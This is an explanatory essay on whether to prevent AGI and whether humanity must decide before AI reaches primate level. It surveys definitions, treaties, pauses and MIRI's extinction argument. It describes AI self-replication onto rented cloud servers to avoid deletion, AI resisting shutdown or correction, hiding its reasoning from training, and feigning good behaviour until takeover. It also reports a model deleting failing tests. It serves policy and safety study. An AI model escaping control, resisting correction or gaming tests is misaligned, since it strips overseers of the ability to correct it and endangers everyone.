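# Should humanity prevent artificial general intelligence, and must it decide early?

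## What preventing AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental tasks and can act on its own for long periods. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were founded with the aim of building it. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop them, either permanently or until somebody can show that such a system would be safe. Others would let the work continue under rules, and still others want it to go ahead as fast as possible. People also disagree about timing, and some think humanity must decide while AI is still less capable than a monkey or an ape.

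### The basic terms

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could do almost any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

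Later definitions differ mostly over which humans the machine has to match. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher bar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where "full" AGI performs at or above the level of top experts in essentially every field, which no single person can do. Aguirre also breaks AGI down into high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the danger in systems that combine all three.

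Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* summarises a route to it that the statistician Irving John Good described in 1965. A machine good enough at rewriting itself would produce a version even better at doing so, and so on in an "intelligence explosion".

Compute is the amount of computer processing used to train or run an AI system. Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Aguirre estimates that models of early 2025 such as GPT and Claude took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, they would need about a billion years to do that many. Processing on this scale requires large numbers of specialised chips,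 which is why people who want to stop AGI often propose limiting compute.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. If that gap holds, the public will be able to run models as capable as today's best closed ones within about a year.

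Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. It matters whose intentions count, because an AI that always obeys its user would help a criminal as readily as a doctor, while one that serves the public will sometimes refuse an order. Aguirre adds that developers can train a system to act as people wish and still not know what it would pursue if left to itself.

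### Why "human level" is a poor measure

People often shorten the definition of AGI to "human-level AI". Aguirre gives two reasons why this shorthand does not work. Humans differ enormously in ability, so there is no single level to reach. Intelligence also has many parts, so a machine can be far ahead of people in some and far behind in others, a pattern researchers call "jagged".

Hendrycks and colleagues measured this jaggedness. They divided cognition into ten abilities, following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, weighted each at 10%, and scored two OpenAI models. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, reached 57%. Both models have since been superseded, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The total of 57% describes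 this profile poorly, since a person who matched it would be a gifted student who could not remember yesterday's lesson.

Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single number with a separate score for each of ten faculties, ranging from perception to social cognition. An AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the score for each faculty would be the share of people the system beats. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anybody. A system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some things that most people can do.

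People also confuse how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. Musser draws this contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

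So it is no surprise that informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", a performance that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats as marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted one to name. Four academics at the University of California San Diego had already argued in *Nature* that AGI is here, as Johnson reports for the university. On DeepMind's own scale, by contrast, the systems of early 2026 were "emerging" AGI and had not reached "competent", according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

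Even an agreed test may not settle whether a system is AGI, because the score can depend on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% when the testers used their standard software and 99.9% when they used software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

This matters for policy because a law must specify what triggers it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, but the companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed term, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If two companies with good lawyers could not use the term successfully in a contract, a treaty that simply banned "AGI" would probably fare worse. A workable rule has to limit something inspectors can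 measure.

### What AI can do as of December 2026

Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for days on jobs that span several occupations. It can work for 12 hours without help if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it needs to succeed 80% of the time. In February, Bengio and colleagues had put the limit for reliable software work at tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Astra also scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI has put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AI also does a growing share of AI research. The Singapore agenda of Bengio and colleagues says developers now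 use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Newer models have followed Astra since September. AI systems still have weaknesses, however. Astra scored only 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench, and a small San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave without question.

### The range of choices

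The strictest choice is a permanent ban, which no research result could reopen. Few people ask for that. Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and compares this with the limits societies have placed on nuclear weapons and human bioengineering. But he allows that humanity may one day choose to build such systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. A permanent ban needs a reason that would hold even if AGI were shown to be safe, and such reasons exist. AGI that did exactly what its owners told it could still replace most workers and leave power with a handful of companies, and better alignment would not prevent either.

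Prevention could also mean a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions hold. The best-known version is a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. More than 71,000 people have signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, bases the demand on worries ranging from lost jobs and liberties to human extinction.

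*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out how such a prohibition might work as a treaty. The institute is a non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, since these would let developers get more from less compute. People could keep using today's AI. The halt could last for decades, and would end when researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment.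 The signatories of the public statement also want the public's consent, so their terms would still forbid a safe superintelligence that most people did not want.

A pause is a temporary halt to making the most capable AI systems more capable. If it has a fixed length, work resumes when the time is up, whether or not anyone has learned how to make the next system safe. Such a pause is therefore much easier to agree to than a prohibition, but much less useful to someone who thinks making AI safe will take decades.

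Governments could also slow development without halting it. They might license each large training run, hold developers strictly liable for harm, or cap compute at a level that rises over the years. Aguirre proposes caps and liability as ways to prevent AGI altogether. Once governments can enforce a compute cap, they can use it to slow AGI or prevent it, depending on where they set the limit.

Regulation of uses governs what people do with AI and leaves its capability alone. One such measure on the Singapore agenda is checking commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that a would-be attacker with an AI adviser still cannot obtain the materials for a pathogen. Rules on use are the most familiar kind of law and the least disruptive to industry. But they depend on someone being able to detect the use, which is hard when a person runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

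The loosest policy on this scale sets no restraint beyond ordinary law, so companies build whatever they can pay for. A government may also help them race ahead while it slows its rivals. Scher and colleagues list that strategy among the alternatives to their own, along with two that do not fit neatly on the scale: a joint international project, which would still build advanced AI but without the competition, and a policy of letting defenders benefit from new systems early.

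### Preventing AGI and preventing superintelligence

A person can oppose superintelligence and accept AGI. The public statement covers only superintelligence, so someone could sign it while hoping for machines that do the work of a good accountant or laboratory scientist. They might reason that people have long experience of supervising minds about as able as their own, but none of supervising minds far more able. Someone mainly concerned about employment would oppose AGI too, because it puts the accountant's job at risk even if superintelligence never follows. Aguirre also draws the line at AGI, and would have developers build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

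How much the answer for AGI can differ from the answer for superintelligence depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI means a system equal to one well-educated adult, a society would have plenty of room to stop between AGI and superintelligence. If it means a system equal to the top experts in every field at once, working at machine speed, there would be hardly any room. If Huang is right that AGI has already arrived, preventing it would mean withdrawing systems from use, while preventing superintelligence would still mean not building it.

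Allowing AGI while forbidding superintelligence would also be difficult in practice. Scher and colleagues direct their treaty at superintelligence, which they consider the irreversible threat, but they would halt progress before anyone creates AGI able to automate AI research. They expect that such a system could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, too quickly for a second round of negotiation. Anyone who wants to allow AGI but not superintelligence has to explain how to stop development in that interval. That might be possible if AGI still needed large amounts of compute that governments controlled.

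### The timing argument

According to the timing argument, humanity must decide about AGI before AI reaches primate-level intelligence, which is general problem-solving ability comparable to a monkey's or ape's. The reason given is that after that point an AI could copy itself across the internet and evolve there faster than people could respond, so nobody could enforce a decision to stop.

The claim that humanity must decide early about AGI is often paired with the claim that it should decide to stop. The argument, if it succeeds, supports only the first claim. A government could accept it fully and decide early to build AGI under strict security, on the ground that a careful developer should get there before a careless one. Conversely, a person could want AGI stopped and think the primate threshold is a fantasy. Scher and colleagues don't use the threshold, but they still call for acting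 quickly because they expect an agreement to become harder to verify as AI chips spread and AI begins to accelerate its own development.

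## The argument for deciding before AI reaches primate level

The timing argument has five premises and a conclusion. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. An AI as flexible as a monkey or an ape could keep itself running in new surroundings. A monkey in a strange forest finds food and avoids leopards without instructions. The AI would have to find processing power, pay for it or steal it, and avoid deletion.
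2. Software can copy itself in minutes wherever there is suitable hardware, whereas a chimpanzee mother has one infant about every five years.
3. Copies that vary and compete would improve far faster than animals do, because a generation could last hours and a copy could pass on whatever it had learned.
4. The step from ape to human was short by evolutionary standards, so an AI at ape level might need only a modest improvement to match people.
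5. Once copies had spread, nobody could recall them all.
6. Humanity must therefore decide about AGI before AI reaches primate level.

No single author seems to have put all six steps together, but most of them appear in older writing.

### Butler, Turing and Joy

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, already contains the idea that people can stop machines only for as long as machines depend on them. Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, was writing less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which people did the selecting by building whatever served them best. Machines still needed people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. Butler thought this would last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which people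 might well supply because it would be in their interest. He therefore called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he answered, it proved that "the mischief is already done". The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant.

Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, as he recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that grew out of it. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded people to do so. In the treatise's first chapter, its imaginary author fears how quickly machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He wants their progress "checked while we can still check it", even if that means destroying machines he admits are harmless. He also expects delay to make stopping more harmful, because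 people already rely on steam so heavily that its sudden withdrawal would bring anarchy, and their reliance is growing. The Erewhonians destroyed their machines anyway, and the civil war over it is said to have halved their population.

The treatise also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. By the same reasoning, an AI could spread widely without being able to copy itself. People already copy open-weight models onto their own computers because they find them useful.

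Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing offered this as a forecast and did not propose a ban.

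Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up some technologies because they could self-replicate. A bomb goes off once, he wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He saw this danger in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought a small group with the right knowledge could use them to cause a catastrophe, because they didn't require rare materials or large facilities. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

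He called his remedy "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He thought defences were about as dangerous as the threat. An artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, for instance, might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He also thought the last chance to assert control was approaching fast. The final step to the atomic bomb had been large and difficult, but the final step to a self-replicating technology might be small and take everyone by surprise.

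Joy drew on the history of weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and a treaty followed in 1972. Joy argued that it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country is safer if it never creates them. This closely resembles the timing argument. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty and still ran a large secret programme.

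Joy was less worried about software spreading through networks than proponents of the modern argument are. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, and he regarded runaway copying inside a network as a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down the network. He feared replication in the physical world. Anyone who cites Joy to warn about software loose on the internet therefore has to explain how it would do more damage than he expected, perhaps by earning money and hiring people.

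The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### From robots to the internet

The physicist Michio Kaku proposed a threshold close to primate level in 2010. He told Big Think, a website that interviews experts, that machines were then as smart as insects and would go on to match mice, then dogs and cats, and probably monkeys by the end of the century. He said they could become dangerous at the monkey stage, because monkeys "can formulate their own plans". Kaku repeated the sequence in a 2018 interview, reported by Creighton (2018) in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, and said he was not worried about a robot takeover because it was a hundred years away.

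That date looks far too late now that AI systems plan and carry out work lasting days. Kaku's reason for choosing monkeys is more useful. He chose them because they can make plans that nobody asked for, and that is the ability that matters. He proposed a chip that would shut a robot down if it had murderous thoughts, but the chip couldn't stop a program that had copied itself to another computer.

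In Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, Sir John Dermot Turing makes the same objection to pulling the plug. He argues that an AI able to distribute itself across the world's networks "has escaped in the instant that it is invented".

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 post from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, describes how this might happen. The AI opens an account with a cloud provider, rents a machine, installs its own weights and starts the new copy. If a suitable chip costs a dollar an hour, the AI has to earn that much to keep running, and it can spend anything extra on more copies.

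Small differences in earning power would then have large effects. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each one pays for 0.9 new copies on average before somebody shuts it down. After 50 generations, about five copies remain. If each pays for 1.1 new copies, there are about 117,000. The post's author expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks the result could still resemble an endemic virus.

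Deleting every copy of the AI would be hard. People would already have shared the original model over file-sharing networks and could start it again, and copies could lie dormant on private computers. Turning off the internet would disrupt the deliveries that feed cities, and even then one surviving copy could begin the process again.

The author thinks society could probably stop crude early versions, but that the point of no return comes when an AI can also adapt to avoid detection and resist shutdown. The author puts the chance that this would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%, a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. The author also says an early decision would be unpopular, because AI will mostly do good until it can adapt in this way, and people will want to keep developing it.

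### Yudkowsky and Soares on waiting to see

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for acting early but do not name a level of intelligence as the deadline. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, an entry in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject waiting because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, and they compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. A chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size, and someone who could examine only the brains could not have told which species would reach the moon. Similarly, AI engineers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do before they run it.

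*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* explains how smooth progress can lead to an abrupt change. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Adding uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if that average is just below one, but grows exponentially if it is just above. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI will cross at least one threshold of this kind, perhaps when it can build better AI, or when developers fix a single weakness such as poor long-term memory. They add that AI developers can achieve a three- or fourfold increase in size, like the one from chimpanzee to human brains, in very little time. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4, released four years later, has 1.8 trillion according to an unofficial estimate.

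Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a clear alarm either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that early failures will look minor, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think a real disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI, and its maker could blame whoever misused it and offer to build a smarter one. They cite COVID-19 as an example of a possible warning that changed little. Researchers still debate whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, yet by August 2025 work that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered around the world. They do think a warning could help if governments had prepared their response beforehand.

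Their reasoning does not require an AI to escape onto the internet, because people could lose control of AI development inside a laboratory with no outward sign. But the same reasoning also undermines the primate deadline. If nobody knows where the threshold is, it may not lie at the level of a monkey, and a government that aimed to decide just before AI reached that level might be years too late or too early.

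Ignorance of the threshold cannot settle the timing by itself, however. Butler did not know where it was either, and if people had followed his advice in 1863 they would have given up more than a century and a half of machinery to escape a danger that was nowhere near. Waiting another year is a mistake if

*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the probability of crossing the threshold in that year, *L* is the loss if that happens, and *B* is the value of what people gain by waiting, including what they learn. Being unsure of *p* does not make it large. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that *L* is human extinction, so even a small *p* is enough. That is a good reply if there is some positive reason to think the threshold could be close. Today there is one, because AI is improving quickly and already does part of the work of improving itself. Butler had only steam engines and watches to go on.

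### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends most on the claim that nobody could recall the copies. If the authorities could find and delete every one, they could let AI reach primate level, see what happened, and delete the copies afterwards if necessary. The internet would then create no deadline, though something else might.

The claim about flexibility only determines when the deadline falls. An AI might need more than primate-level intelligence to keep itself running, since no monkey could rent a server, and then the deadline would be later. If people ran the copies for it, like Butler's bees, the deadline could be earlier. Either way, removing the word "primate" would leave the rest of the argument intact. The word may have to be removed, because current models far outperform monkeys at mathematics and programming and people can still make decisions about AGI.

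Fast copying leaves little time between the first escape and a spread too wide to reverse. If copying were slow, governments could wait for the first escape before responding. Fast copying depends on suitable hardware, however. A large model that needs scarce, specialised chips can run in few places, and the owners of those chips may notice it.

The time an escaped AI would need to get from ape level to human level is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which its copies improve. The deadline of deciding before primate level follows only if that time is shorter than the time people need to respond. Very fast improvement could make it short enough even over a long distance, and so could a short distance with slow improvement, so refuting only the claim about speed or only the claim about distance may not be enough.

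The AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged the comparison with apes in a written debate with Yudkowsky. Ngo had once found it compelling, but after studying the details he concluded that a sharp cultural shift caused part of humanity's rise, and that nothing like it will happen when developers train AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI has its own advantages, since developers can run more and more of it, whereas nobody can join human brains into a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning. The ape-to-human step is therefore weak evidence for either fast or slow improvement in AI.

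If the copies spread but never improved much, the internet would have a permanent population of monkey-level programs. That would be expensive and unpleasant, much like the nuisance Joy described, but governments could still stop the companies that were building something better. An escape would prevent humans from deciding whether to build AGI only if the escaped AI could develop into AGI without those companies.

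The six steps also leave out two assumptions. One is that governments could enforce an early decision, since otherwise making it early achieves nothing. The other is that the spreading AI would do serious harm. Being unable to take it back would not be enough, because people cannot take back most of what they release into the world, and usually this does not matter.

### Deciding early and deciding to prevent

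Governments could meet the deadline without banning AGI, for instance by letting a few laboratories build it on isolated computers, forbidding the release of weights, and making cloud companies check who rents large numbers of chips. People who believe that self-copying AI could not be contained disagree about what to do. Sir John Turing wants people to prepare for it and "shape the evolution" of it. *We might be dropping the ball* proposes a nonproliferation treaty.

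Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent AGI because they believe superintelligence would kill everyone, whether AI improves quickly or slowly. They make a separate argument in their entry on thresholds, where they write that thresholds make it more important to react soon. They mock the idea of watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon, since the first half of that journey took millions of years and the second took two days. Someone could accept this argument, reject the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, and still want AGI built.

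The argument for an early decision supports prevention only if no safeguards would let a laboratory build AGI without a serious risk of losing control of it, and the benefits would not justify that risk. The six steps don't show this, because they describe only what happens after an escape.

Governments that are unsure what to do have some reason to start with a temporary halt, because they can lift a halt later but cannot undo a spread. This reason is weaker if the halt does serious harm, such as delaying medical treatments by years, or if only careful developers obey it. A halt in one country protects nobody while a laboratory in another carries on, because one escape anywhere would be enough to start a spread.

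The premises also support a stricter rule than a ban on AGI. If a monkey-level AI can escape and evolve into AGI, a law that forbids AGI but allows monkey-level AI takes effect too late. Governments would have to control the weaker systems as well, including harmless ones, just as the Erewhonians destroyed machines that their own philosopher did not fear. That could mean taking away products that people already use every day.

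## The case for not building AGI

People who want to stop AGI have different reasons, some of which would remain even if somebody found a reliable way to control it. Anthony Aguirre objects to machines that could replace people altogether, and thinks more limited ones would bring most of the benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Other opponents say the public never agreed to the project, or worry that the machines themselves might suffer.

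### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre judges an AI system by how independently it acts, how wide a range of tasks it covers and how well it does them. Systems that are strong in only one of these worry him least. His examples in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, include a program that bids in auctions by itself, a small language model that can discuss anything but not very well, and AlphaGo, which plays superb Go and does nothing else. Systems that are strong in two are more useful and need more care. He would bar only systems that are strong in all three.

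He singles out the combination because it makes people effective and hard to replace with software. Somebody has to decide what a machine does next if it lacks autonomy, and fit its results into the rest of the work if it lacks generality. A machine with all three properties needs neither kind of help, and could take over a whole job or eventually a whole company.

Under Aguirre's description of Tool AI, developers could still build systems that answer questions without acting, general systems at human level, and systems that combine several models with ordinary software in ways people can follow. He requires that people make the important decisions and that developers guarantee limits on what a system can do wherever it acts alone. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, which engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields.

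Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will supply some of these guarantees. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to much longer ones. AI has since become very good at writing and checking proofs. But a proof covers only what someone has stated mathematically. It is fairly easy to state that a machine stops when an operator presses a switch, but much harder to state that it will not talk the operator out of pressing it.

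He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" if they built AI tools but not AGI. Medical researchers could use the tools to work faster, and AI could assist the millions of talented people the world already has. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but argues that almost everyone who waits will still enjoy the benefits later, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. People who are already ill may not live long enough to benefit.

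AI tools would also bring dangers, including chemical weapons advice, fraud, unemployment and manipulation. Aguirre's answer to whether society could manage these dangers is "a clear…maybe". He is hopeful only if the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra is already well beyond that level.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This leaves open whether people could someday build it safely by other means. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the reasoning at length in *The Problem*. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above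 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be, but a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips.

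MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently. The chess program Stockfish finds a way around whatever its opponent does, even though it has no feelings about winning. An AI that can finish a long, complicated project must deal with obstacles in the same way. People who try to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles too, because either step would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. An AI with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

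MIRI argues that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goal. They write the training procedure but not the model it produces, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI *Grown, Not Crafted* in their book's online supplement. Specifying what developers want is one problem, but MIRI considers getting any chosen goal into the system a more serious one. It compares training to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. This gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI might acquire goals that earn high scores during training but produce quite different behaviour afterwards.

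Developers also cannot check which goals they have produced. Researchers who study the inside of models still understand only a little of what they find. Tests of behaviour can mislead, because an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it could seize it. If developers train a model against any sign of dangerous thinking, it may only learn to hide that thinking.

MIRI then considers a superintelligence with the wrong goal. It suggests imagining, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, so that they do about 200 years of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI still expects them to win any conflict. It argues that the AI would have reason to act against humans even if it did not hate them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, and humans use resources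 and could build a rival superintelligence.

MIRI rejects reasoning from some economists that suggests a stronger party would still gain by trading with a weaker one, since people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars. It concludes that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree it would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky took a similar view in TIME in March 2023, when he declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little.

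An argument with this many steps can be alarming without justifying a figure of 90%. Suppose each of five claims has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true: AI goes far beyond human ability, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are wrong, nobody finds out in time, and it kills everyone. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is much lower than MIRI's estimate but still an extraordinary risk for a company to take.

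The weakest claim is probably the one about wrong goals. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, but developers do not draw a goal at random. They train on huge amounts of human writing and feedback, examine the result and train again, which natural selection could not do. The comparison with evolution gives good reason to think training can miss its target, but it does not establish that the miss would usually be fatal.

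### Whether there is only one try

The argument also depends on whether anyone can learn to control a superintelligence by practising on weaker systems. Readers of *The Problem* debated this on LessWrong, where one defender of MIRI's view compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. In this analogy, the owner must get things right the first time the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, however much experience the owner has with the baby and whether it takes a day or ten years to grow.

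A critic replied that whether a change of circumstances matters depends on what changes. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The critic agreed that one change is frightening, because an AI that is plotting against its developers may reveal this only once it can succeed. But the critic saw no particular reason why methods that prevent plotting should suddenly fail when an AI becomes strong enough to take over. The critic also thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years to work with near-human systems.

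The defender asked readers to suppose that 24 things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If developers notice early signs of 12 and correctly imagine another six, six will still surprise them. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a good record with weak systems may not be enough to establish that stronger ones are safe.

The critic seems to be right about the pace. According to MIRI's essay, AI overtakes people very soon after it can do a task at all. That poorly describes what happened in chess or programming, and another defender conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. Developers have now had some time with systems that match skilled people at many kinds of work. Whether that time makes anyone safer depends on how they use it. The defender pointed out that an Anthropic model had been deleting tests its code could not pass, and that AI development had not halted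 worldwide while someone found a remedy.

### Making superintelligence illegal

If one laboratory's mistake could kill everyone, it is not enough for the other laboratories to be careful. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, therefore wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a superintelligence would act on its own objectives, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person decides to use it. Miotti sees no technical solution coming, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Even if a scientist did find a solution, nothing would oblige a rival company to use it.

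ControlAI does not trust companies to restrain themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) gives an example. In August, OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating on its own scale. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether models reach such levels.

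Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Its members could use sanctions and export controls against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Enforcement would rely on the few companies that make advanced chips. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans.

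Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although many people once thought controlling them was hopeless. But several countries built nuclear weapons after the nonproliferation treaty took effect, and the world survived because a country can own them without using them. If Miotti is right about superintelligence, one successful builder would be enough to cause a disaster, so a ban would have to work much better than the treaty has.

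A much larger group calls for a prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute published on 22 October 2025, a date that Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms. The signatories' exact conditions for lifting the prohibition are:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
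2. "strong public buy-in"

The words "will be done" require more than a safe design. A scientist might think such a design existed and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it. The signatories do not specify who counts as a scientist or how broad the consensus must be. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. In practice, it would work as a ban until someone met the conditions, which nobody can do at present.

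The condition about the public rests on a separate objection. A company that exposes everyone to a serious risk ought to have their permission, however confident its engineers are. In a poll of Americans that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The poll does not support the claim by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because some of that 95% may want regulated development or have no opinion. The 64% is better evidence of public opposition, though it comes from a campaigning organisation and from one country. This objection would also disappear if the public changed its mind.

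### Harm from an AGI that obeys

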